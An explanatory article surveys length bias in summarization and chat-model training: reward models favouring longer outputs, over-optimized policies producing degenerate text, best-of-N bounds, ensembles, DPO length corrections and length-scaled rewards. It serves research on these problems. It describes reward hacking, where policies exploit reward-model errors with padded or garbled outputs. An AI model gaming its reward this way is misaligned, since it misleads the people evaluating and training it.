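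A more direct test would have the policy write summaries that match the references in length, then ask labelers to compare the two. Current models make this easier. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) tests several ways to reach a target length without further training, such as sampling many summaries and keeping one that fits, or having the model revise its draft. In one test, the target was the length of each CNN/DM reference. On another dataset, the methods brought summaries closer to the requested length while maintaining or improving judged quality.

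### Length in earlier summarization research

From 2000 to about 2015, researchers evaluating news summarizers usually avoided the problem by setting a length limit in words or bytes, as the Document Understanding Conferences did in their shared tasks. Some early benchmarks tested several lengths. According to Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, researchers mostly stopped doing this because they assumed that writing reference summaries of every length would cost too much.

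Neural summarizers then began to determine the length of their own summaries, and researchers switched to the F1 version of ROUGE, which combines recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary) with precision (the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference). In theory, precision should penalize summaries that are too long.

*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) found that F1 scores on CNN/DM rose steeply with length at first and declined only beyond about 100 words. The 16 systems in the study averaged 43 to 85 words, so F1 did not penalize longer summaries in that range. Even a system that picked sentences at random scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85.

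Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each system's score by the random system's score at the same length, which reordered the systems considerably. Lead-3, whose summaries were the longest at 85 words, fell from fourth place to eleventh. A summarizer that selected sentences and then compressed them had scored much worse than the version without compression, 0.362 against 0.409, but after the adjustment it scored better, 1.47 against 1.38. Sun and colleagues point out that this method favors short summaries, because they can more easily beat a random summary by a wide margin.

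In a small test, Sun and colleagues also had workers read the openings of news articles, cut to at most 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, alongside a reference summary and rate how well each opening captured the key points. The average ratings were 4.13, 4.55, 4.94 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale. Ratings for verbosity showed no clear trend. The method of selecting text was the same at every length, so the rise came from including more of the article. But when Sun and colleagues compared different systems, they could not tell whether longer summaries rated higher because they selected better content or because they included more of it.

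Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tried to make human evaluation less dependent on general impressions. They split each reference into small facts and asked workers which of them appeared in a system's summary. A longer summary has more chances to include a fact, so they also calculated a score with a penalty for length:

$$\tilde f = f \cdot \exp\!\left[\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

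Here $f$ is the share of facts present, $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to summaries longer than the reference. The longest system, GSum, averaged 78 words and included 44.5% of the facts, while the shortest, GLOBAL, averaged 56 words and included 36.4%. The penalty lowered their scores to 34.9 and 34.1, reducing GSum's lead from 8.1 points to 0.8.

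This penalty assumes that the reference has the right length, which Sun and colleagues had called a fairly strong assumption. The 2020 log-ratio regression does not need this assumption, because it compares systems at equal lengths without specifying the right length. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, since some readers want brief summaries and others want fuller ones.

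The wording of the task can reverse the effect of length on ratings. When workers rated how closely a summary matched the reference, instead of how well it covered the article, the correlation between ratings and length was −0.55. All 12 systems wrote summaries that were longer than the references on average, so a longer summary usually differed more from its reference.

### Giving each summary a budget

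In its next summarization project, OpenAI changed the question and asked labelers, many of whom had worked on the 2020 project, to judge each summary by how well it used its length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project trained a model to summarize whole novels by summarizing short sections and then summarizing those summaries.

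If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, labelers were to imagine that each summary's length was its writer's token budget, and to choose the writer who had used the budget better. The longer summary had to contain more important information to be chosen. The instructions also counted unnecessary small details as a fault in coverage, which the published 2020 scale had not.

Wu and colleagues found that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality, so they did not adjust their results for it. They still limited summaries to 128, 192 and 384 tokens at successive levels, but the summaries did not often reach these limits. When labelers wrote training examples, the researchers suggested a range of lengths so that the model would generate summaries of varied length.

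This is encouraging evidence that instructions can weaken a length preference before it enters the training data. But the texts, models and length limits had also changed, so the comparison was not controlled, and a small effect may remain even if it was not statistically significant. A budget also doesn't determine how long a summary should be, so the researchers must choose the length themselves. Labelers who follow the instruction perfectly will rate a good 100-token summary and an equally good 200-token one the same, even if every reader would prefer the shorter one.

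## What the reward model learned about length and what optimization did with it

A test with edited summaries suggests that labelers' mild preference for longer summaries became stronger as it passed through the reward model to the policy. Policies optimized too heavily against the reward model wrote bad summaries, though the 48-token limit kept those summaries from becoming very long.

### The edit test

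Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Some were reference summaries and others came from the supervised baseline. Different labelers then chose between the original and the edited version without knowing which was which, and the researchers checked which one the reward model scored higher. The table, from the paper's appendix, shows how often the edited version won.

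| Kind of edit | Reward model, 1.3B | Reward model, 6.7B | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

For edits that shortened the summary, the main text gives slightly different figures of 62.6% for the 6.7B model and 76.4% for people. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the model trails people by at least 10 points in both sets of figures.

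The test helps separate length from quality because a judge who rewards length and a judge who rewards information should disagree when an editor improves a summary by shortening it. The 6.7B model did as well as people when the improvement added text, but clearly worse than people when it removed text. A reward model that was simply less accurate than people would have done worse on both kinds of edit.

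The reward model may have undervalued conciseness rather than responded to length itself. An edit that adds text probably supplies a missing fact, while one that removes text may cut a needless detail. Either fault would teach a policy to write longer summaries. The set of edits was small, and the paper gives no margins of error for the results on them.

The averages in the last row imply that only about a quarter of the edits made a summary shorter. Labelers trying to improve a summary usually lengthened it, which suggests that longer summaries deserved some of their extra reward.

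### How often the reward model chose the longer summary

The researchers also tested how often the rule "pick the longer summary" matched the reward model's choices. The table shows these results next to the labelers' figures for the same four sources. The margins are standard errors.

| Source of both summaries | Rule matched 6.7B reward model | Rule matched labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 1.3B, Reddit | 54.3% ± 2.3 | 54.4% ± 1.3 |
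| Supervised baseline, 6.7B, Reddit | 60.3% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
| Trained policy, 6.7B, Reddit | 59.8% ± 2.2 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| Supervised model trained on CNN/DM, 6.7B, news | 64.7% ± 1.4 | 62.4% ± 1.4 |

The reward model chose the longer summary more often than labelers did in three of the four sets. Only the gap in the second row, 3.4 points, is clearly larger than chance would produce. The average of the four gaps, weighted by precision, is about 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the errors are independent, so the difference is probably real but small.

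Even a real difference would not show that the model exaggerated labelers' preference for length, because individual labelers are inconsistent. Suppose labelers share a standard that favors the longer summary 60% of the time, but each labeler departs from it at random in 18% of comparisons. Two labelers would then agree about 70% of the time, and each would choose the longer summary only 56% of the time. The real figures for the 6.7B baseline are close to these. A reward model that had learned the shared standard perfectly would choose the longer summary 60% of the time, as the actual model did.

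The edit test is better evidence that the model exaggerated labelers' preference for length, because labelers' inconsistency cannot explain the result. Random choices pull a judge's results toward 50%, so inconsistency would have made labelers worse at recognizing a good shortening edit, yet they still did better than the model.

The problem was more serious for the smaller reward model on the trained policy's summaries, where its choices matched the length rule 62% of the time and labelers' choices only 57% of the time. A reward model has to score such summaries in the later stages of training, so length had the most influence where labelers' preferences were hardest to predict.

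### Artificial tests

Stiennon and colleagues also made pairs of summaries in which one should clearly be better and recorded how often the reward models gave that one the higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
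| Post's first three sentences | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | Post's first two sentences | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | Post's first three sentences | 63.0% | 56.4% |

The first two results show that the models did much more than measure length. A summary with swapped roles has almost the same words and length as the original, so a model has to recognize who did what to whom to tell them apart. Small corrections could also change the score substantially. When an editor replaced "a guy" with "my ex" in one summary, the score rose by 0.69, which doubled the predicted odds of winning a comparison. The models made mistakes here too. In a story about a smashed phone, an editor corrected what the writer had lost from "a good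 friend" to "a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64.

Repeating the title doubles the length without adding information, yet the larger model scored the repeated version higher 42% of the time. The smaller model did so only 15% of the time, although it did slightly worse on the edit test. The larger reward model was therefore not safer in every respect. The training data probably had no comparisons between a summary and the same text written twice, so the models had to extrapolate from more ordinary differences.

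The question test used posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller model still scored the version with "What should I do?" higher 66% of the time. This looks like a shortcut learned from the many relationship posts in the data, which often end by asking for advice. A good summary of those posts should include the question.

The last two rows contain another sign of a preference for length. The larger model scored a post's first two sentences above the reference 26% of the time, and its first three sentences 44% of the time. The third sentence may have added useful information, so this is weaker evidence than the repeated title.

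### Over-optimization

The 2020 team tested how far training could raise the reward model's score before the summaries got worse. They trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier 1.3B reward model trained on about three quarters of the final data. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

With light optimization against the reward model, labelers liked the summaries more as the policy moved away from the supervised baseline. With further optimization, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with labelers' choices.

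Among three policies trained against this reward model, halving the penalty weight from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. A weight of 0.07 produced a distance of 9.4 nats. The final 1.3B policy, which used a newer reward model, ended at 18 nats.

The most extreme policy reached about 250 nats. Over 48 tokens, that makes each token, on average, at least 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised baseline. One reference summary describes a landlord who has not repaired a broken fridge after a month. The policy's version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help.

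The researchers describe these samples as long and low in quality but still roughly faithful to the posts. All eight published samples contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls". Each is 30 to 34 words long, while the reference summaries for the same posts range from 15 to 64 words. The policy had converged on one high-scoring format and used it for every post, regardless of how long a summary the post needed.

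The pleas for help may come from the same fault as the "What should I do?" result, since both involve a 1.3B reward model and a request for advice. But the two reward models were different versions, and nobody tested which phrases in the strange summaries raised the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the rise and fall more systematically. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled the data for other reward models, and the researchers then measured how policies trained on those models scored with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

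$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, so the KL divergence there is $e^2$, or about 7.4 times as large. If a policy were best at 20 nats, for example, the formula would have it lose all its gains by about 148 nats.

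### Best-of-N sampling

A simpler way to use a reward model needs no further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised baseline writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Stiennon and colleagues tested values of N up to 2,048 and calculated the distance from the baseline with the formula

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

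For N = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Reaching 14 nats, where the larger PPO policy ended, would require more than 3 million summaries per post.

The 2020 paper treats the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Choosing the better output from any number of samples can at most double that output's probability, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

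The error comes from drawing the same output more than once. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With N = 64 and δ at one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. The 2020 figures are therefore probably close to correct for posts that the baseline could summarize in many ways, but less reliable for posts where it gave one short summary a high probability.

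Labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be similar in quality, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the baseline. Distance from the baseline in nats therefore does not by itself show how much a policy has exploited the reward model's errors.

Best-of-N can choose the baseline's longer summaries, but it cannot develop a new style as PPO can. It still over-optimizes if the measure is poor enough. When the researchers chose summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with their reward models.

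### What the token limit prevented

Under the 48-token limit, a policy that started with 32-token summaries could make them at most 50% longer. After that, it could raise its score only by choosing different tokens.

This may explain why the most extreme policy's failures are mainly strange phrases rather than rambling. Its summaries omit articles and most pronouns, which leaves more room within the length limit for words that the reward model scored highly. The final policies sometimes used a milder version of this style. A summary that begins "Been casually seeing girl for 3 weeks" received the top rating on every scale, so compression can be useful. Reddit users also write this way, and the researchers did not test a higher limit, so the limit's role is an inference.

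Length increased more in later projects with looser limits. In a chat experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training against a length-biased reward raised the average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Summaries of the same Reddit posts have also doubled in length.

### Reward-model ensembles

Averaging several reward models may reduce their errors if the models make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the 2020 Reddit comparisons. The researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and turned each one into five reward models.

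Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often gave different summaries the highest score. Two of the largest models, which differed in their initial training, gave the same summary out of 16 the top score only 40% of the time. A policy trained on one reward model could therefore learn to exploit errors that the others did not share.

Best-of-64 sampling with a single large reward model produced summaries that beat the supervised baseline's 85% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Averaging the scores of five large reward models raised this to 90%. The next table shows the judge's average score for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The small reward models had 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion.

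| KL penalty weight | One small model | Five small models | One large model | Five large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With one small reward model, weakening the penalty first raises the score and then lowers it sharply, as in the 2020 experiment. The ensemble reduces the fall but does not prevent it. The score does not fall with the large models, but the judge may share their errors because it was trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model as the judge.

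Using an ensemble of reward models did not solve the length problem. With an ensemble and the weakest penalty, summaries roughly doubled in length during training, even though the summaries labelers preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every reward model in the ensemble had learned to score long summaries highly, so averaging could not remove the error. The policy could write up to 128 tokens, which left much more room for growth than in 2020, although the two projects counted tokens differently.

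The longest run of text shared by a summary and its post also doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues interpret this as more copying, and the preferred summaries in the data did copy slightly more than the rejected ones. But the summaries were also twice as long, so the proportion of copied text may have changed little. This measure cannot show a return to the whole-sentence copying that Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019.

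### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues kept the original length limit and repeated the full process with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. The 6.9B PPO policies also beat the supervised models at every length relative to the reference, so extra length alone did not explain their advantage, although their win rate still rose with length.

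Policies trained with and without reward rescaling did about equally well at the same length, so the lower win rate after rescaling probably came mostly from the shorter summaries.

Two of the 1B runs failed through over-optimization, at KL distances of about 50 and 85 nats. Their total rewards, even after the KL penalty, were higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The failed policies ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", so length was again not the obvious fault. The 1B reward models were a likely cause, because they agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

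### Training without a separate reward model

DPO can exaggerate a preference for length even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred summaries in the Reddit comparisons averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a difference of 8%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs wrote summaries about twice as long. DPO learns from existing pairs and does not score new summaries during training, so it has no equivalent of the rule that penalized PPO policies for running past the limit.

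Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $|y|$ is the length of summary $y$ in tokens. α now sets the strength of the length correction, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

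If α is 0.05 and the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer, the length term is 0.5. At the start of training the other terms are zero, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.62 instead of 0.50. Because length already explains part of the choice, the pair changes the policy about a quarter less than it otherwise would. If the preferred summary is 10 tokens shorter, the pair changes the policy about a quarter more.

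The correction kept summaries much closer to the supervised model's length. With GPT-4 as the judge, it slightly lowered the win rate on Reddit posts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Corrected models had a win rate close to 15% higher than an uncorrected model whose summaries were equally short because of a strong KL penalty. Limiting length directly therefore reduced quality less than constraining the whole policy.

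Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the length correction did not stop over-optimization. They trained models of three sizes on the same Reddit data with DPO and two related methods. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, with or without the correction. Models with weak KL penalties often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

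Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a summary's length predicted the reward implied by the trained model's probabilities. Length was a better predictor for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and for models that stayed close to their starting point than for those that moved further away. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. If so, a stronger KL penalty can shorten summaries while making length a larger part of what the model has learned.

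A correction can also push length too far in the other direction. In math experiments in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the original reward favored short answers, and training without a correction shortened responses by 35%. With three progressively stronger corrections, the change in length was −4%, +13% and +34%, although neither shorter nor longer answers were more likely to be correct.

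## Longer answers in chat-model training

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as "often excessively verbose" when it announced the model in November 2022. It attributed this to the trainers who ranked the model's answers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to "well-known over-optimization issues".

That sentence ends with two footnotes, which cite the 2020 summarization paper and the study of over-optimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Both follow the words about over-optimization, so the remark about trainers has no citation of its own, although the 2020 paper had also found that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI gave no figures for the length of ChatGPT's answers.

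An example in the announcement suggests how extra length can earn a reward. A user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, answers in 45 words as if this had happened. ChatGPT's answer has 180 words. Its first sentence, which has 23 words, points out that Columbus died in 1506, and most of the rest describes what might surprise him today. A trainer would have good reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer because of that first sentence, but a reward model trained on that choice would also give credit to the other 157 words.

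### Two earlier OpenAI projects

InstructGPT applied the summarization project's method to requests of every kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, noticed that the model sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions". One example was a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, but the model wrote 97 words that began by calling the outcome unpredictable and listed factors such as the distance between the ball and the pumpkin at the moment of impact.

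The researchers suspected that they had partly caused this hedging by instructing labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Labelers may then have favored hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to favor them too. If so, labelers could have made answers longer without preferring length itself, because hedging adds words. The evidence is informal, since the researchers noticed the problem while using the model and picked the pumpkin question to illustrate it.

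The instructions for the final evaluations also discouraged "overly long or rambling answers". The team revised its instructions during the project, so labelers may not have had this advice when they made the training comparisons.

The other project, WebGPT, trained GPT-3 to search the web and write roughly paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did not measure how training changed the length of answers, but their criteria for labelers gave longer answers some advantage. The criteria ranked unsupported claims as most important, then whether the answer addressed the main question, then additional helpful information, even if it did not answer the question directly. Irrelevant information came last, although labelers could give it more weight in extreme cases.

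### What had changed since summarization

InstructGPT could write about 1,000 tokens, roughly 20 times the 48-token limit of 2020, so a policy that gained reward by adding text had far more room to do so.

The requests were also more open-ended. A summary of a Reddit post has little to add once it covers the post's points, but a list of ways to regain enthusiasm for a career can keep growing. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 46% asked for original text, 11% for brainstorming, and only 4% for a summary.

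Finally, only about 9% of the prompts called for answers based on a supplied text, such as summarization and answering questions about a passage. For the rest, labelers had to rely on their own knowledge or do research to check an answer. When labelers cannot easily tell which parts of an answer are true, a long answer that looks thorough has an advantage.

WebGPT reduced this last difficulty by attaching quotations from web pages to each answer. Labelers judged whether the quotations or common knowledge supported each claim, and a comparison took about 10 minutes on average. The quotations helped labelers find unsupported claims but did not show how much a good answer should include.

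### How much reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how answer length grew during training. They used language models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and three public preference datasets. The first was WebGPT's comparisons. The second paired answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more votes as better. The third was synthetic dialogue in which a language model wrote both replies, using prompts meant to make one better than the other. For example, the prompt for the worse reply might ask for unhelpful output.

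For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a policy. The last row of the table shows how much of the rise in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT questions | Technical questions | Synthetic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
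| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's labelers preferred the longer answer about as often as the 2020 labelers preferred the longer of two Reddit summaries. The preference was mild in both cases, but length increased much more once the policy had room to write more.

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens. They found the difference in average reward before and after PPO within each group, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

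$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a length group, $w_b$ is its share of all answers, and $\bar r_b$ is its average reward. NRG stands for non-length reward gain. Dividing NRG by the total rise in average reward gives the percentage in the table.

Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short and average a reward of 0, while 20 are long and average 1. The overall average is 0.2. After training, 20 answers are short and average 0.1, while 80 are long and average 1.1, so the overall average rises by 0.7 to 0.9. The average within each length group rose by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.7, or 14%.

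The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because few answers from the trained policy were as short as those from the starting model, which left little to compare in most length groups. The researchers therefore trained another policy with a stronger KL penalty, which kept its answers closer to their original length. For that policy, the non-length share of the gain was 15%, which is still small.

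By contrast, answers to the technical questions were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so the policy could not gain much reward by writing more. This may partly explain the higher figure of 53%.

The measure also describes the reward model's scores rather than the quality of the answers. Like the 2020 adjustments, it counts any gain from useful facts in the longer answers as an effect of length.

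The length limits may have affected the WebGPT result too. The policy could write at most 156 tokens during training but 256 when the researchers measured its answers. An average of 230 suggests that many answers reached the limit. If this project had no rule like the one that apparently penalized unfinished summaries in 2020, training would have done little to teach the policy when to stop. Some of the growth in length would then have come from that rather than from a preference for long answers.

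In one published example, the model's answer to a multiple-choice question became correct but much longer after PPO. The question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterward it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but went on for about 150 more words, including an incorrect claim that a magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart.

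### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward rises with the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$, until it reaches a target $L$, and then falls. For WebGPT questions the target was 156, so an answer of 118 tokens would score 0.76 and one of 230 tokens would score 0.53.

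They compared this policy with one trained on the usual learned reward, and with a third method that sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method beat an ordinary answer from the starting model, and the average length of its answers in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT questions | Technical questions | Synthetic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
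| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The first two rows are practically equal. Each win rate comes from 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results do not show that the learned reward was better than the formula.

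Twelve simulated annotators built from OpenAI's language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favor length. However, a preference for length alone would not explain the WebGPT column. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while the policy trained on the length reward won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens.

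Training on the length reward must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so the answers had to become more descriptive to get longer. The weaker results without the penalty fit this explanation, especially for dialogue.

This experiment is therefore weak evidence that judges simply pick the longer answer. It is better evidence that a win rate of about 58% does not show that a reward model has learned what makes an answer good, since a formula that ignored the content did as well.

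### Changing the training

Singhal and colleagues then tried to keep answers short by changing the PPO stage. For the WebGPT questions, three methods produced usable policies. This table shows win rates against the policy from standard training, whose answers averaged 230 tokens.

| Change | Average tokens | Win rate against standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rewards using recent averages | 128 | 49% |
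| Leave out answers above a length threshold | 127 | 48% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120 | 45% |
| No PPO (starting model) | 100 | 42% |

The policy trained with rescaled rewards did about as well as the standard policy while using little more than half as many tokens. If the judge favored length, the shorter answers matched the longer ones despite a disadvantage. Most of the standard policy's 100 extra tokens therefore did little to improve the judge's assessment.

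These changes did not remove the pressure toward length, since answers to WebGPT questions still grew beyond their original length under all of them. A direct penalty on length worked worse, and on the WebGPT and technical questions it kept the reward from rising at all during training.

DPO also lengthened the answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT questions. Changing the algorithm did not avoid the problem, and the researchers looked for its source in the preference data and in what reward models learned from that data.

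### Balancing the preference data

If the preferred answer in the data is usually longer, one remedy is to remove comparisons until it is longer and shorter equally often. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped some of the pairs in which it was longer until the numbers matched.

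They then measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the correlation between its scores and the lengths of eight answers to the same question. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose perfectly linearly with length, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Preference data | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data |
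|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Technical questions | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Synthetic dialogue | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation for WebGPT but left the reward model barely better than chance. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. If longer answers still won more often in the held-out comparisons, the model would be expected to lose some accuracy because it could no longer use that pattern. But a model that had learned much else about quality should have stayed well above 50%.

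The results were more encouraging on the technical questions, where the reward model lost its preference for length and was still right 62% of the time. A policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and beat the policy from standard training 57% of the time. At least for these questions, the data contained enough information about quality for the reward model to learn something more useful than length.

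For dialogue, balancing the preference data by length hardly changed the correlation between length and reward. To see why reward models might rely on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked their predictions over several passes through the original training data. The models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, as did most of their confident errors. The researchers suspect that a small number of easy examples, in which the longer answer was clearly better, had a disproportionate effect on training.

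Another remedy added pairs in which an answer to the right question was ranked above an answer to a different one. This trains a reward model to check relevance and does not target length directly. On WebGPT questions, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. The resulting policy wrote 139 tokens on average and was about as good as the standard one. For dialogue, however, the policy's answers became longer than under standard training and won only 44% of the time.

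Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model to recognize harmless answers. Its scores fell slightly as answers grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, which makes sense because short refusals are often harmless. PPO did not increase length with this reward model, so it does not lengthen answers under every reward. Length grew when the reward model scored longer answers higher, a bias that the 2020 reward model also had.

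### Watching length during training

The problem persisted in much larger models. The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) trained its 456-billion-parameter model M1 on both tasks that a program could check, such as math problems, and more open tasks, such as creative writing. For the open tasks, a language model acted as the reward model. It compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it −1 if it was worse, 0 if similar and 1 if better.

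MiniMax found that this reward model gave higher scores to longer answers even when a concise one might have been better. The company first tried to correct the bias before reinforcement learning began by varying the lengths and sources of the reward model's training examples, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and adjusting its architecture. These measures often failed to keep the bias from affecting the policy.

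A possible reason is that the policy keeps changing, as in the earlier experiments. A reward model can pass a test on existing answers and still give high scores to a new kind of long answer that the policy later learns to produce.

MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training. When answers became longer without a matching improvement in task success or depth of reasoning, the company recalibrated the reward model. It also limited extreme reward values so that superficial features such as length would have less influence. MiniMax gives no figures for these steps, so it is unclear how often the company intervened or how much shorter the answers became.

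### Scaling the reward by length

The March 2026 study *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives figures for a different remedy. The researchers trained two models from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on chat prompts. To keep answers from roughly doubling in length, as they did under standard training, they multiplied each answer's reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

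$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

$R_i$ is the original reward, between 0 and 1, and $\ell_i$ is the answer's length. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Because the formula uses the group's average, it does not put every answer at a disadvantage when a question needs long answers.

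An α of 0.33 worked well in the researchers' tests. At that value, an excellent answer with a reward of 0.9 keeps 0.68 if its length is average and 0.77 if it is half as long, a gain of 0.09. For a poor answer with a reward of 0.05, being half as long adds only 0.005, so a policy gains little by writing short, useless answers.

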